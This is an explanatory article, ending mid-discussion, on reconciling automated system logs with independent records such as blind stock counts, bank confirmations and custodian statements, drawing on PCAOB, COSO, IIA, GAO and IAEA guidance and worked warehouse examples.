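# Checking automated system logs against independent records as an audit control

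## What reconciliation tests and why a log cannot confirm itself

Reconciliation, a routine familiar from accounting, means comparing two records of the same events, explaining every difference and correcting whichever record is wrong. Companies reconcile bank accounts, customer and supplier balances, and stock. One of the two records is usually a system log, a record that a system automatically keeps of its own transactions or actions, such as a stock ledger that updates with every scan.

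Suppose a warehouse system shows 1,290 units of a product, but two employees count 1,262 at six in the evening. At least one figure must be wrong about what was on the shelves at six, but the gap of 28 units doesn't show which. Perhaps 28 units left the building without being scanned, or a clerk recorded a full delivery that was actually short. The employees may have missed a pallet. The timing could also explain the gap, if a lorry left with 28 units at ten to six and the paperwork reached the system at ten past. It would therefore be premature to write the units off as stolen, or to change the system's figure to 1,262, which would close the gap without anyone learning what caused it.

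The stock count is useful because the people who made it looked at the shelves rather than the system's figures. This makes it an independent record, meaning a record of the same events made by someone who observed them separately and is not controlled by the party being checked. For payments, the independent record is usually a bank statement.

Published definitions of reconciliation are mostly alike, but they differ on whether the records must come from different sources. MFSA's *Reconciliation*, a one-sentence definition from Malta's financial regulator, defines it as analysing two related records, finding the cause of any difference and bringing the two into agreement. Two printouts from the same database would satisfy that definition, and they would always agree, whatever stock was actually on the shelves. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Reconciliations* (2026) closes part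 of this loophole by requiring that the records come from different sources and that staff keep documentation of how they resolved each difference.

The lorry's late paperwork would be a reconciling item, a specific event or error that explains part of the difference between two records. It arises from the cut-off, the moment that decides which period an event belongs to in each record. The lorry left before the warehouse count, but the log recorded its departure after the count. Accountants may put unexplained differences or unidentified amounts in a suspense account until someone can explain them.

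### Why protecting a log does not complete it

Suppose someone carried the 28 units out through a side door that has no scanner. The system would record nothing, so its log would be identical to the one it would hold if the units were still on the shelf. A person who studies only the log cannot tell the two situations apart. Passwords, backups and seals that expose later edits protect only entries the system has already written, so they cannot reveal a removal that was never recorded.

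Protecting a log from alteration does not prevent false entries. If a clerk records a delivery that never came, even a perfectly secure log will preserve that false record.

A log can still reveal some of its own faults. If entries are numbered in sequence and a number is missing, someone may have deleted an entry. If the log shows more units of a product leaving than ever arrived, some entry is false or missing. These checks are easy to run and worthwhile, but they catch only faults that disrupt a pattern. An event that was never given a number leaves no gap in the sequence, so passing these checks is only weak evidence that the log is accurate.

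Reading more of a log cannot confirm that the log is accurate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States, applies the same principle to audit evidence in general. Under its standard *AS 1105*, auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

The same standard lets auditors either test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information directly or test the company's controls over them. Testing the controls doesn't require a second record to compare with the log, but in practice it still requires evidence from outside the log. In a warehouse, for example, the auditor would check whether every door has a scanner and whether a lorry can leave without being scanned. Learning how entries are created can give the auditor good grounds for expecting a complete log, though the log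 could still omit goods that left through a door nobody thought to check.

### The two directions of testing

Auditors distinguish between a log's occurrence, meaning that every recorded event happened, and its completeness, meaning that every event that happened was recorded. A log may have either one without the other. Auditors test occurrence by tracing log entries to independent records, and completeness by tracing independent records to log entries.

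To test occurrence, the tester picks an entry in the log and looks for it in an independent record. For example, if a payments log shows $5,000 paid to a supplier, the tester looks for that payment on the bank statement. If it is not there, the payment did not happen, or at least not as recorded. To test completeness, the tester works in the other direction, picking a payment on the bank statement and looking for the matching log entry. If there is none, the log is missing a payment.

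Neither test can find the error that the other finds. Sampling entries from the log will never turn up the missing $5,000, however large the sample, because it isn't in the log. If an auditor starts from the bank statement instead, the sample can't include a logged payment that the bank did not make. Auditors call the first test vouching (from the record back to its support) and the second tracing (from the support forward to the record). eCampusOntario's *Auditing Financial Functions*, a textbook chapter for internal auditors, lists both among the tests of revenue.

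The same logic applies to physical goods at a stock count. According to Masomo Msingi's study notes for accounting students, choosing items on the floor and looking them up in the records tests whether the records are complete, while choosing lines in the records and looking for the goods tests whether the goods exist. Existence is the counterpart of occurrence for assets held at a given date, and the PCAOB's standard treats the two as a single category.

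Comparing totals alone skips both tests. For a second product, the system and the count might both give 500 even though the log includes a delivery of 20 units that never arrived and omits 20 units that a customer returned. The errors cancel, so comparing totals misses them both. Only matching individual events would reveal them.

The 28 units that left by the side door show a distinction that matters for any log of actions. As a statement of stock, the system's record lists goods that are not there, which is a failure of existence, and a tester who goes from the record to the shelf will find it. As a list of movements, the same log lacks a departure, which is a failure of completeness. The empty shelf shows that something happened, but not when or through which door. To find the departure itself, a tester has to start from something that registered it separately, such as a camera at the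 gate or a carrier's collection notes. Many events, such as data transfers, leave nothing like an empty shelf to inspect.

Testers should put more effort into the direction that is more likely to catch the error they fear. Under PCAOB rules, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the test looks for overstatement or understatement. A manager whose bonus rises with the value of stock has a reason to record goods that do not exist, so the tester should begin with the log. A company that wants to hide its debts will leave invoices out, so it makes sense to begin with the suppliers.

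### Who runs the comparison and who tests it

A control is a routine that management operates to prevent or detect errors, and reconciliation is one. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define a control more broadly, as any action by management, the board or other parties to manage risk and make an organisation more likely to meet its objectives. Under either definition, the daily work falls to management. In the warehouse, a manager orders the count, staff carry it out, and an accountant traces the 28 units and corrects whichever record is wrong. A supervisor then reviews the result, which is still part of management's own routine. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor wants supervisors to check that staff reconcile on time and that they clearly explain and fix the differences.

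Duties within management also need some separation. *The Quaestor*, a Rochester Institute of Technology newsletter, tells university departments that reconciliation works as a control only with segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person handles it from start to finish. A clerk who both records deliveries and counts the shelves can change the count to match the records.

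Internal auditors, who work outside the routine, later check whether the reconciliation is well designed and whether staff actually carried it out. The IIA's *Assessing Internal Control*, a chapter of a standard handbook for the profession, uses numbers to explain why design comes first. A well-designed control with a 15 percent error rate still achieves its purpose 85 percent of the time, while a badly designed one never really achieves it, even with no errors. For example, if staff compared the stock system each month with a spreadsheet exported from that same system, they could do it punctually for years and find no differences, yet learn nothing about what is on the shelves.

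The IIA standards allow internal auditors to advise on how to set up a reconciliation, as long as the auditors do not take on management's responsibilities. Running the monthly comparison would mean taking on one of those responsibilities, and the auditors would then be testing their own work.

In *Specific considerations*, written for the accountancy body ACCA, Laudato explains that the external auditor's task is to gather enough evidence for an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole are free from material misstatement, with high but not absolute assurance. At $10 each, the 28 missing units are worth $280, which would not change the auditor's opinion of a large company's accounts. The warehouse manager and the internal auditor may care much more, since the missing stock can point to an unwatched door.

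External auditors attend stock counts and may also repeat a company's reconciliation, which the PCAOB calls reperformance. But attending a count covers only the time of the visit, and people may count differently when an auditor is present.

### Where the practice is codified

The main text on controls is *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) by COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting*, a handbook for companies that must assess their own controls, describes it as the predominant framework in practice. COSO's guidance on control activities, the actions an organisation takes to carry out management's directives on risk, lists reconciliations alongside approvals, verifications and performance reviews. One of the worked examples describes reconciliation as "regular, independent comparison of different sets of data"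 and classes it as a detective control, meaning that it finds errors after they occur instead of stopping them beforehand, as a preventive control does.

That wording has less authority than its frequent use might suggest. COSO states that its compendium of approaches and examples does not take precedence over the Framework. Under the Framework's relevant principle, management chooses the mix of control activities, provided they reduce the organisation's risks to an acceptable level.

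Another of the examples shows that a strong check can cover only one direction. Before a company pays a supplier, its system compares the purchase order, the invoice and the record of goods received, and it blocks the invoice if they differ by more than a set threshold. COSO's table lists this three-way match as addressing occurrence, valuation and rights, but not completeness. The match begins with an invoice that came in, so it does not detect goods that arrived without one.

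Standard 14.1 of the Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect on 9 January 2025 and replaced a 2017 version, according to Grant Thornton (2024), does not mention reconciliation by name. It requires internal auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information counts as more reliable when the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, when something else corroborates it, or when it comes from a system with effective controls. A log from a well-controlled system therefore counts as more reliable even without corroboration. Information is sufficient only if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

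The IAASB, the board that writes the international auditing standards, is revising ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence for external auditors. The existing text, as quoted in ICPAK's manual for Kenyan accountants (*Audit Evidence*), defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses in reaching the conclusions behind the opinion. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed a new definition to suit digital records and tighter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. The board is separately revising its standards on inventory and on confirmations from outside parties. It will review those drafts in December and, if it approves them, open consultation in February 2027 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026).

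The American standard is the most direct about how to handle a discrepancy. When evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, PCAOB rules require auditors to perform the procedures needed to resolve the inconsistency and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The standard also ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it alone. A recent amendment qualifies that preference for fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). When a company gives auditors electronic information that it received from outside, they must examine where the information came from, how the company processed it, and whether anyone changed it. Even a bank statement, if the company supplies the file, has been in the company's control before the auditor receives it.

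## Choosing a record that is independent of the system

Handling by the company is only one of the things that can spoil an outside record. Before anyone starts comparing, the checker should ask five questions about the record that is supposed to test the system log:

- Who observed the event?
- Who wrote the record?
- Who can change it?
- Does it draw on the same data feed as the log?
- How did it reach the checker?

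Two reports from the warehouse database, such as a list of stock on hand and a list of the month's deliveries, are not independent because both are built from the same scans. If a clerk enters a delivery that never came, both reports will include it. Comparing them might still expose a fault in one of the reporting programs.

A bank statement that the cashier forwards is only partly independent of the cashier. The bank moved the money and wrote the statement, and the cashier can't alter the bank's books but can alter the copy. Editing an amount in a PDF takes a few minutes, and leaving out a page or a whole account takes even less time. The forwarded statement will catch honest mistakes, such as a payment of $540 that the cashier logged as $450, but it gives little protection against a cashier who steals.

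If the checker gets the statement directly from the bank, the cashier cannot edit it. But some of the information on the statement may still come from the company's own system. When a company pays its suppliers electronically, its system sends the bank the instructions, and the payee's name and reference on the statement often come from those instructions. If a clerk sets up a false supplier under a familiar name, both the log and the statement may show that name. The bank itself observes how much money left and which account received it. A record can therefore be independent for one fact about an event and not for another, so the checker should compare the facts that the outside party observed.

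A record's independence depends as much on who can alter it later as on who creates it. A security firm may run the camera at the warehouse gate, but if the warehouse manager has the password to the recorder, the footage is not independent of the manager. Similarly, a gateway, which is a component that an AI agent's actions must pass through, keeps its own log, but that log is not independent of the agent if the agent can edit it.

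### Physical counts

Usually nobody outside a warehouse keeps a running record of what is on its shelves, so someone has to create the independent record by counting.

In a blind count, the count sheet lists the product and its location but not the quantity the system expects. If the sheet showed that quantity, a counter who found 1,262 units where the system expected 1,290 might assume a miscount and write 1,290, and a hurried counter might not count at all. The checker would then be comparing the system's figure with itself. Blind counts are slower and produce more differences to investigate, because a counter who writes 126 instead of 1,262 gets no warning on the spot. Some of those differences will be the counters' own errors.

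Staff also have to control the count sheets, because a lost sheet removes stock from the count and an extra one adds stock that isn't there. *Audit Approaches for a Computerized Inventory System* (1980), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, uses the example of a men's suit manufacturer that counts its suits on prenumbered cards. The counter and the recounter both initial each card. Staff log the first and last card number in every batch and note which cards are used, unused or void, and the computer lists any number that is missing or appears twice. These steps would expose a card that someone left out, added, or changed from void to used after the count. Clerks then type every card into the computer twice and compare the results, since a mistyped product number may be valid for another product. The example company used punched cards, but handheld scanners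 need similar controls, because a count file can also go missing or reach the system twice.

Staff should not move goods during a count. If a pallet moves from an uncounted aisle to a counted one, the counters miss it, and if it moves the other way, they count it twice. Deliveries that can't wait go to a separate area. Before the count, staff write down the numbers of the last goods-received note and the last despatch note so that they can tell later which paperwork falls before the cut-off and which after.

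*The control environment and the role of reconciliation procedures*, Lydon's article for Irish accounting students, includes an exercise that shows why those numbers are useful. A stock report for a memory chip ends the year at 85 units. The last goods-received note of the year was number 880 and the last despatch note was number 300, yet the report includes a receipt of 80 units under note 891 and a despatch of 200 under note 302. The system dated both in late December, so the dates alone would not have raised suspicion. Both transactions belong to the following year, and without them the balance is 205. An accurate count on the last day of the year would therefore have differed from the system's figure by 120 units, even though no stock had been stolen or lost.

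When a count and the system disagree, a second person should recount the item without seeing either figure. Recounting only the items that disagree misses errors that appear in both figures. If nobody scans a pallet when it arrives and the counter also misses it, the two figures match and nobody looks again. Also recounting a sample of the matching items gives some chance of finding such errors.

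People make ordinary mistakes when counting stock. *How Do Inventory Records Become Inaccurate?*, by Datascan, a firm that sells stock-counting services, lists missed items, double-counted items and wrong manual entries, and notes that one mistyped product code makes two records wrong. Counters also mistake boxes of twelve for single units, or count empty sealed cartons as full. If staff overwrite the system's figure with a bad count, the log carries the counter's mistake until the next count.

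An annual count covers all stock on one date, which suits the accounts, but the warehouse has to stop and the counters are often temporary staff who don't know the products. An error can also go unnoticed for up to a year, by which time the person who could explain it may have left. In cycle counting, staff count a few products each day or week, so they find errors sooner and can count valuable or troublesome products more often. Firms rely mainly on cycle counting to keep their records accurate, according to the Supply Chain Management Review, a trade journal. But if the stock system generates the daily list, staff go from the records to the shelves and never look for goods that the system doesn't list. They can find such goods by counting everything in a given aisle, whatever the system lists there. Because the warehouse keeps working during cycle counts, each count also needs its own accurate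 cut-off.

The date of the count also matters. The suit maker in the AICPA guide counts its stock on 31 October and relies on the stock system to carry the figures forward to the date of its accounts. The count does not check what the system records between those dates, so the accounts depend on the log for that period.

### How often counts contradict the stock system

In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) found that 65 percent of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer were inaccurate. Other writers cite this figure most, but it doesn't measure the size of the errors. Kang and Gershwin (2004) cite an earlier publication by the same researchers, apparently on the same data, in which about 20 percent of the records differed from the physical stock by six or more items, so roughly 45 percent of all records were off by one to five. Any mistakes in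 the physical counts would also raise the 65 percent figure.

DeHoratius and Raman found that 26.4 percent of the total variation in inaccuracy lay between product categories and only 2.7 percent between stores. A retailer with little time for counting would therefore do better to focus on its least accurate categories than on its least accurate stores. They also found that inventory auditing practices were among the factors that reduced inaccuracy.

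Later publications give similar or higher rates. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, put the share of wrong records in retail at 50 to 70 percent at any time, and a paper from the ECR Group, a retail industry group, gives 65 to 80 percent. Neither range is a new measurement, and both papers cite DeHoratius and Raman among their sources, so much of the apparent agreement rests on counts made at one retailer about two decades ago. Separately, the Supply Chain Management Review describes what it calls anecdotal evidence from a large electronics retailer, where 25 percent of the product records were already wrong before a new store opened. No customer or shop assistant could have caused those errors, so they probably came from the distribution centre.

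How a study defines an error affects what its percentage means. If *p* is the physical count and *s* the system's figure, the signed error is *p* − *s*, and the simplest measure is the percentage of records where this is not zero. Glock and colleagues give the example of three products with counts of 12, 49 and 99 against system figures of 10, 50 and 100. The signed errors are +2, −1 and −1, which add up to zero although every record is wrong. Adding the errors without their signs gives 4, and the simplest measure gives 100 percent. The 37 papers they reviewed used such measures 47 times, and only 9 of those uses preserved the direction of the error. Glock and colleagues also object to the common practice of dividing the error by the system's figure. They would divide by the physical stock, because the error is a departure from the actual stock, not from what the company believes it has.

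The direction of an error matters because many shops reorder automatically from the stock record. If the record shows ten units and the shelf is empty, no sale can lower the record, so the system may never reorder. If the record is too low, the shop orders goods it doesn't need. Glock and colleagues cite an experiment by Rekik and others (2025) in which correcting the records raised sales by 4 to 11 percent. Even small errors may therefore be worth finding, though a shop with hundreds of cans of beans has little reason to look for five missing ones.

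### Confirmations and direct access

Banks that hold an organization's money and customers that owe it money already keep their own records of those balances. The checker can read the statements they issue, ask them to confirm particular facts in writing, or look directly in their systems.

Statements take little effort to obtain because suppliers and banks produce them anyway, but they usually go to the company first. Lydon therefore has the auditor check a supplier reconciliation against the supplier's original statement, and a bank reconciliation against the bank's own confirmation. The statement also has to cover the right date. In one of Lydon's exercises, a supplier hasn't yet sent its December statement, so the client compares its December ledger with the November statement. After two adjustments the difference is zero and the reconciliation looks as tidy as the others, even though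 the client has no December figures from the supplier.

A confirmation is a written reply that the outside party sends directly to the auditor. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) governs confirmations in audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so it first applied to companies with December year-ends in their 2025 accounts. The PCAOB replaced the previous standard partly because of its age, which the board put at more than 30 years. According to the Federal Register (2023), the board's inspectors also kept finding problems with confirmations, and the board had brought cases over failures such as auditors losing control of the process.

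Under the new standard, the auditor selects the items, sends each request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor asks the outside party to send it again, and if nothing arrives, treats it as a nonresponse. An answer by telephone alone also counts as a nonresponse. The standard lists signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a reply, such as an unfamiliar return address, a missing signature, or no copy of the original request. Many auditors send requests through an electronic intermediary, whose controls they must evaluate. If the company can override those controls, for example because it owns part of the intermediary, the auditor may not use it.

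A confirmation request that states the expected figure has the same problem as a count sheet that does. A customer who reads "you owe $8,400, please confirm" may sign without looking anything up. A blank form asks the customer to fill in the amount, which the PCAOB considers potentially more reliable, but fewer customers reply because it takes more effort. A negative confirmation asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees, so silence may mean that the customer agrees or that they threw the letter away. Under the standard, negative confirmations are not sufficient evidence on their own. Auditors may use them alongside other tests, mainly where the risk is low, there are many small items, and the auditor has good reason to expect few errors.

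A confirmation is also only as reliable as the person who answers it, so the standard tells auditors to consider whether the outside party has a motive to mislead them. A customer who has secretly agreed to return the goods next month could truthfully confirm the balance today, so auditors should also consider asking about the terms of transactions that carry significant risk. A request about the accounts in the ledger cannot reveal a loan that the company left out of it, so auditors should consider asking the bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported bank balances that did not exist. A genuine reply from the right bank is the natural test for that kind of falsehood.

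Under the standard, auditors can use either confirmation or direct access to the outside party's own information to check cash that third parties hold and money that customers owe. For example, an auditor might view the company's account on the bank's secure website, opening the site independently because a link from the cashier could lead to a convincing copy. If customers rarely answer confirmation requests and past experience suggests they won't this time, the auditor may instead use evidence the company has received from outside parties, such as later payments from the customer or a carrier's shipping papers. If the risk is significant and the auditor used neither confirmation nor direct access, the auditor must tell the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit.

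### Outside information that the company supplies

That fallback has the same problem as the cashier's PDF. The amended AS 1105 addresses it by requiring the auditor to trace the information's history and either test the information for changes or test the company's controls over it. For a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year, the amendment first applies to the 2026 accounts, which auditors will mostly sign in early 2027.

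One of the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) shows how an external record can lose its independence without anyone intending it. A company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank, converts it into a format that its accounting system can read, and stores it there. The auditor wants to check recorded sales against this data, but the conversion could have dropped or changed entries, and people at the company may have access to the stored version. So the auditor compares a selection of the payments with the bank statements, whose reliability the auditor has already evaluated separately. The auditor could instead test the controls over the feed.

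In another example, a company's tax manager types statutory tax rates into a system and later gives the auditor a file of them. The auditor compares the file with the rates on the tax authorities' websites. This may be easier than checking whether the manager's copy matches the download, and it makes that check unnecessary because the auditor has compared the rates with their original source.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) makes an exception to this rule. The board will not fault an auditor for skipping the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. The staff give the example of thousands of small supplier invoices that arrive as PDFs and stay in the company's files as received. Testing each one for tampering would cost more than it could save.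 But the exception depends on the auditor's own judgement of risk, so forged invoices could go untested if they are small and look ordinary.

### Independent records for six kinds of log

Independent records are easy to identify for stock and bank accounts, but harder for some other logs. Shares and bonds can be checked against a statement from the custodian, the institution that holds them for the investor. If the custodian pools many clients' holdings in one account, the total can be right while the split between clients is wrong. Hours worked are harder to check, because often the only witness is the employee who fills in the timesheet. Gate records from the building's owner show that employees were present but not that they were working, and they don't cover people who work at home.

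Many companies track their cloud usage on a dashboard that draws on the provider's own meter. Checking the provider's invoice against that dashboard is much like comparing two reports from one database. The check becomes useful only if the company keeps its own log of what it ran, such as when each machine started and stopped. Even then, the invoice comes from the provider, which earns more if the figure is too high.

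The costs below are rough rankings, since actual costs depend on volume and on what the outside party charges.

| System log | Best independent record | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Blind count by people who neither handle the goods nor keep the ledger | Covers one moment; counters miss items or count them twice | High: staff hours and interrupted work |
| Cash at the bank | Balance that the checker gets directly from the bank | Leaves out accounts at banks that nobody thought to ask | Low for each account |
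| Payments | Bank's list of transactions, which the checker downloads | Proves that money moved, not that the company owed it | Low for access; matching takes longer as volume grows |
| Securities | Custodian's statement, which goes straight to the checker | Pooled accounts can hide whose securities they are | Low to moderate |
| Time worked | Entry and exit records from the building's owner or the client's site | Presence is not work; no record of work at home | Moderate, with privacy limits on use |
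| Cloud usage (the company's own log) | Provider's itemised usage record | The provider gains from overstatement; the company's log may use the same meter | Low for the record; moderate for keeping a separate log |

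## Matching the two records and explaining the differences

When the checker compares the system's report with the independent record, the order of the steps matters, because an early mistake looks like a missing item later. For example, if the report leaves out an aisle, all the goods in that aisle will seem to be unrecorded stock.

### Scope, cut-off and the system's report

The checker first decides which goods, places and dates the two records should cover. In 2002 GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, published a guide to stock counts based on twelve sites at seven companies it regarded as leaders in the field. The guide advises managers to consider goods on the receiving dock, in trailers and in storage run by other firms, and to leave out goods that aren't part of the company's stock. The checker also has to know which event the log records. A loaded trailer in the yard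 should be counted if the system deducts goods only when the lorry leaves, but not if it deducts them when a picker takes them off the shelf.

Both records must also have the same cut-off time. At one of the sites that GAO studied, the system put a hold on every product due for counting that day, and with a few exceptions staff didn't pick or store those products until the counters had finished. Where work can't stop, the checker can use the system's transaction history to adjust the count back to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 6:00, a counter finishes a shelf at 6:40, and the history shows that 15 units left the shelf in between, the checker adds 15 to the count. This adjustment relies on the log, so any mistake in the log during those 40 minutes will carry over into the adjusted count.

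The system's entries usually reach the checker as a report or an exported file, which auditors call information produced by the entity, or IPE. A report can be wrong even when the database behind it is right. *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, lists a query or filter that leaves out relevant data as one cause. A stock report might cover only active locations and so miss the bay where staff put damaged goods. A date range that ends at the first minute of the 31st misses the last day of the month. Some programs also stop exporting after a fixed number of rows.

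The checker should test the report for completeness by tracing from the database to the report, and for accuracy by tracing from the report back to the database. BDO also suggests recalculating important figures and finding out who can change the query and whether anyone changed it during the period. If the data passed through a spreadsheet, someone may have filtered or overwritten rows without leaving a trace. It is safer for the checker to run the report personally, save the settings, and compare the row count and total with the database.

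If external auditors test the controls over a report instead, the PCAOB requires them to include any relevant general controls over the company's computer systems, such as limits on who can change a program. Either way, goods that nobody scanned will be missing from both the report and the database.

### Putting both records in the same terms

Two correct records can disagree because they use different units. GAO gives the example of a box of 20 items that the system lists as 1. A counter who opens the box and writes 20 creates a false surplus of 19. The checker should convert the units before comparing and keep the original figures next to the converted ones in case the conversion was wrong.

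Times cause similar trouble because many systems store them in UTC, the international reference time, while a gate camera may show local time. A lorry that leaves a British warehouse at 00:30 local time on 1 July leaves at 23:30 on 30 June in UTC, so its departure falls in different months in the two records. Identifiers can also differ, since a supplier and a customer often use different codes for the same product, and a spreadsheet may turn product code 00417 into 417.

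The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the US Treasury that keeps the government's central accounts, expects every federal agency to reconcile its own cash records with the Treasury's. Its *Types of Reconciliations to be Performed by Agencies* recommends a written map between the agency's transaction types and the Treasury's. The map can't always match entries one to one, because an agency and the Treasury may summarise the same payments at different levels.

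### Matching entry by entry

The checker, or more often a program, first pairs entries from the two records. Two entries match if they have the same reference and amount and their dates are close enough. Each entry may belong to only one pair. Otherwise, a delivery that a clerk logged twice would match the same delivery note twice, and nobody would notice the duplicate.

Some of the remaining entries will match in groups. A shop's log may list forty card sales that the bank paid in as one sum, or a single order may arrive on two lorries. The checker should group entries by a shared reference, such as a deposit number, and only then see whether the amounts add up.

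The checker puts the remaining entries on two lists, one for those found only in the log and one for those found only in the independent record. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Treasury Financial Manual Guidance*, the unmatched items should add up to the difference between the two totals. Items on one list count as positive and those on the other as negative, and the sum also includes any small differences within accepted pairs. If the figures don't agree, the checker has paired something wrongly or left something out.

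### The warehouse case

The warehouse count gives only a total for six o'clock, so the checker uses suppliers' delivery notes and carriers' collection notes, which record each movement separately.

| | Units |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200 |
| Receipts in the log | +3,400 |
| Shipments in the log | −3,310 |
| **Stock according to the system at six** | **1,290** |
| Shipment that left before six but reached the log afterwards | −20 |
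| Receipt that a clerk logged twice | −12 |
| **Corrected stock** | **1,258** |
| Physical count | 1,262 |
| **Unexplained surplus** | **4** |

A lorry carrying only 20 units left at ten to six, as the carrier's collection note shows, but the log recorded its departure at ten past. The log also recorded one delivery of 12 units twice, since two receipts have the same delivery note number. Both errors made the system's figure too high, so the checker subtracts the 20 units and the 12 units from it.

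The late shipment needs no new entry because the log already deducted those 20 units at ten past six. If an accountant also deducted them, the system's count would be 20 units too low. The duplicate receipt, however, will stay in the log until someone reverses it.

After accounting for these two items, the shortage becomes a surplus of 4 units. A picker may have loaded 16 units instead of 20, in which case the customer will soon complain. The supplier may have sent a few extra, someone may have put a return back on the shelf without logging it, or the opening figure may have been wrong. The counters may also have miscounted, and since a recount is quick, it makes sense to start there. The checker can then ask the customer how many units arrived.

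The errors totaled 36 units (20, 12 and 4), more than the net gap of 28, because the 4 ran in the opposite direction. The surplus of 4 could itself be the net result of larger errors. For example, 30 units returned by customers but never logged and the theft of 26 units would leave the same surplus, although the errors would total 56 units. Some of the sites in GAO's guide therefore calculated both the net total of their adjustments and the total regardless of sign.

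### Finding the cause

A difference can come from timing, an error in the log, an error in the independent record, or an unauthorised event. If the checker can't establish any of these, the difference remains unexplained.

In a timing difference, both records contain the event, but on different sides of the cut-off. The evidence is a document showing when the event happened and the later entry in the slower record. For the late lorry, these are the collection note and the log entry at ten past six.

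The original document is usually enough to resolve an error in the log, as the single delivery note was for the 12 units. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service takes the same approach to government cheques. If the amount printed on a paid cheque differs from the amount the issuing office reported, and there are no obvious signs of forgery, the Bureau changes the reported amount to the printed one and sends the office a copy of the cheque.

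Independent records contain errors too. A bank may enter the wrong agency code, month or amount. When this happens, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service tells agencies to contact the bank for a correction. A company should leave a correct log alone when the bank's statement is wrong, even if the statement looks more official. When a count seems wrong, a second person can recount to determine whether it is.

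An unauthorised event is one that really happened but that nobody entitled to approve it had approved. Someone outside the department should gather the evidence from approval records, cameras, access logs and interviews. Reconciliation finds such events only when they make the two records differ, so it will miss a payment made to a false supplier through the normal system.

An item labelled "unexplained" still needs a deadline and a named person to find the cause. Under the US Department of Defense's rules in *Accounting for Cash and Fund Balances with Treasury* (2025), a reconciliation is complete only when staff have identified every difference, assigned responsibility for it and explained it. By that standard, the warehouse's reconciliation is incomplete while 4 units remain unexplained.

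#### When a timing difference is too old

A timing difference should disappear without further work, so a checker may be too quick to blame timing for any awkward item. The checker can test that explanation by finding out how long the delay normally lasts and looking again once that time has passed. If warehouse paperwork normally arrives within a day, a shipment still missing from the log after a week is an error. A cheque can reasonably take longer, because the recipient may not pay it in straight away.

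The Bureau of the Fiscal Service tells agencies to clear differences within two months, while DoD allows 60 business days, or about twelve weeks. These are generous limits for very large organisations, and most companies could set shorter ones. DoD sensibly counts from the transaction date, because an item that staff discovered late would otherwise look new.

The checker should also follow individual items rather than the total. If a reconciliation shows $10,000 in transit at the end of every month, that may be a different set of payments each time or the same $10,000 that never arrives.

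#### Correcting and approving

Once staff know the cause, they correct the record that is wrong, and someone else approves the change. At all the sites in GAO's guide, managers approved the adjustments, and larger amounts needed a more senior manager. Most of the sites finished their research by the end of the day after the count, because causes become harder to find over time. Four sites also gave each cause a code, such as a picking error or misplaced goods. The sites used 22 codes on average. Managers can use the codes to see which errors keep coming back, and one site improved its records and cut its costs by acting on this information.

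### Tolerances

Finding the cause of a difference can cost more than the difference is worth. A company may therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference that staff may accept without investigating. At the sites that GAO studied, tolerances ranged from zero to 5 percent, and some sites used dollar amounts such as $100 or $1,000. One site investigated every difference for one group of products and only those above 3 percent for another. When a difference was too small to investigate, staff usually changed the system's figure to match the count.

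In the warehouse case, the original gap of 28 units was about 2.2 percent of 1,290, so under a 3 percent tolerance staff would have changed the system's figure to 1,262 and never found the duplicate receipt. Minutes later, at ten past six, the log would have deducted the 20 units that had already left, so the system would have shown 1,242 with 1,262 still on the shelves.

A threshold of $100 would have worked better here. At $10 a unit, staff would have investigated the $280 gap but could have ignored the last $40. Percentages are especially risky for large stocks, since 3 percent of 100,000 phones is 3,000. The tolerance should depend on what an error would cost and on how attractive the product is to thieves, who may learn the limit and stay below it.

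### Gaps within measurement error

Staff can in principle count boxes exactly, but they have to measure powders, liquids and gases, and no measurement is exact. Some gap between the two records is therefore normal even when nothing is missing. Nuclear plants face this problem with uranium and plutonium, where it matters a great deal whether a gap comes from measurement error or theft.

The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, calls the gap material unaccounted for, or MUF:

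MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Strictly, the two middle terms cover every increase and decrease, including material that a reactor produces or that decays. The same formula gives the warehouse's original gap: 1,200 + 3,400 − 3,310 − 1,262 = 28. A positive result means that material appears to be missing. For items that staff can count individually, the IAEA says the result should be zero and any other result needs investigation. For bulk material such as powder, it expects a nonzero result.

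Suppose a plant has a gap of 1.1 kg at the end of a month. To judge it, the checker needs the standard error of each measurement, which is a measure of how far the result typically strays from the true value. Here it is 0.3 kg for the opening inventory, 0.4 kg for receipts, 0.4 kg for shipments and 0.3 kg for the closing inventory. If the four errors are independent, the checker squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

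√(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = √0.50 ≈ 0.71 kg

The squares of the last two errors are also added, even though the formula for MUF subtracts shipments and closing inventory, because subtracting an uncertain figure makes the result more uncertain.

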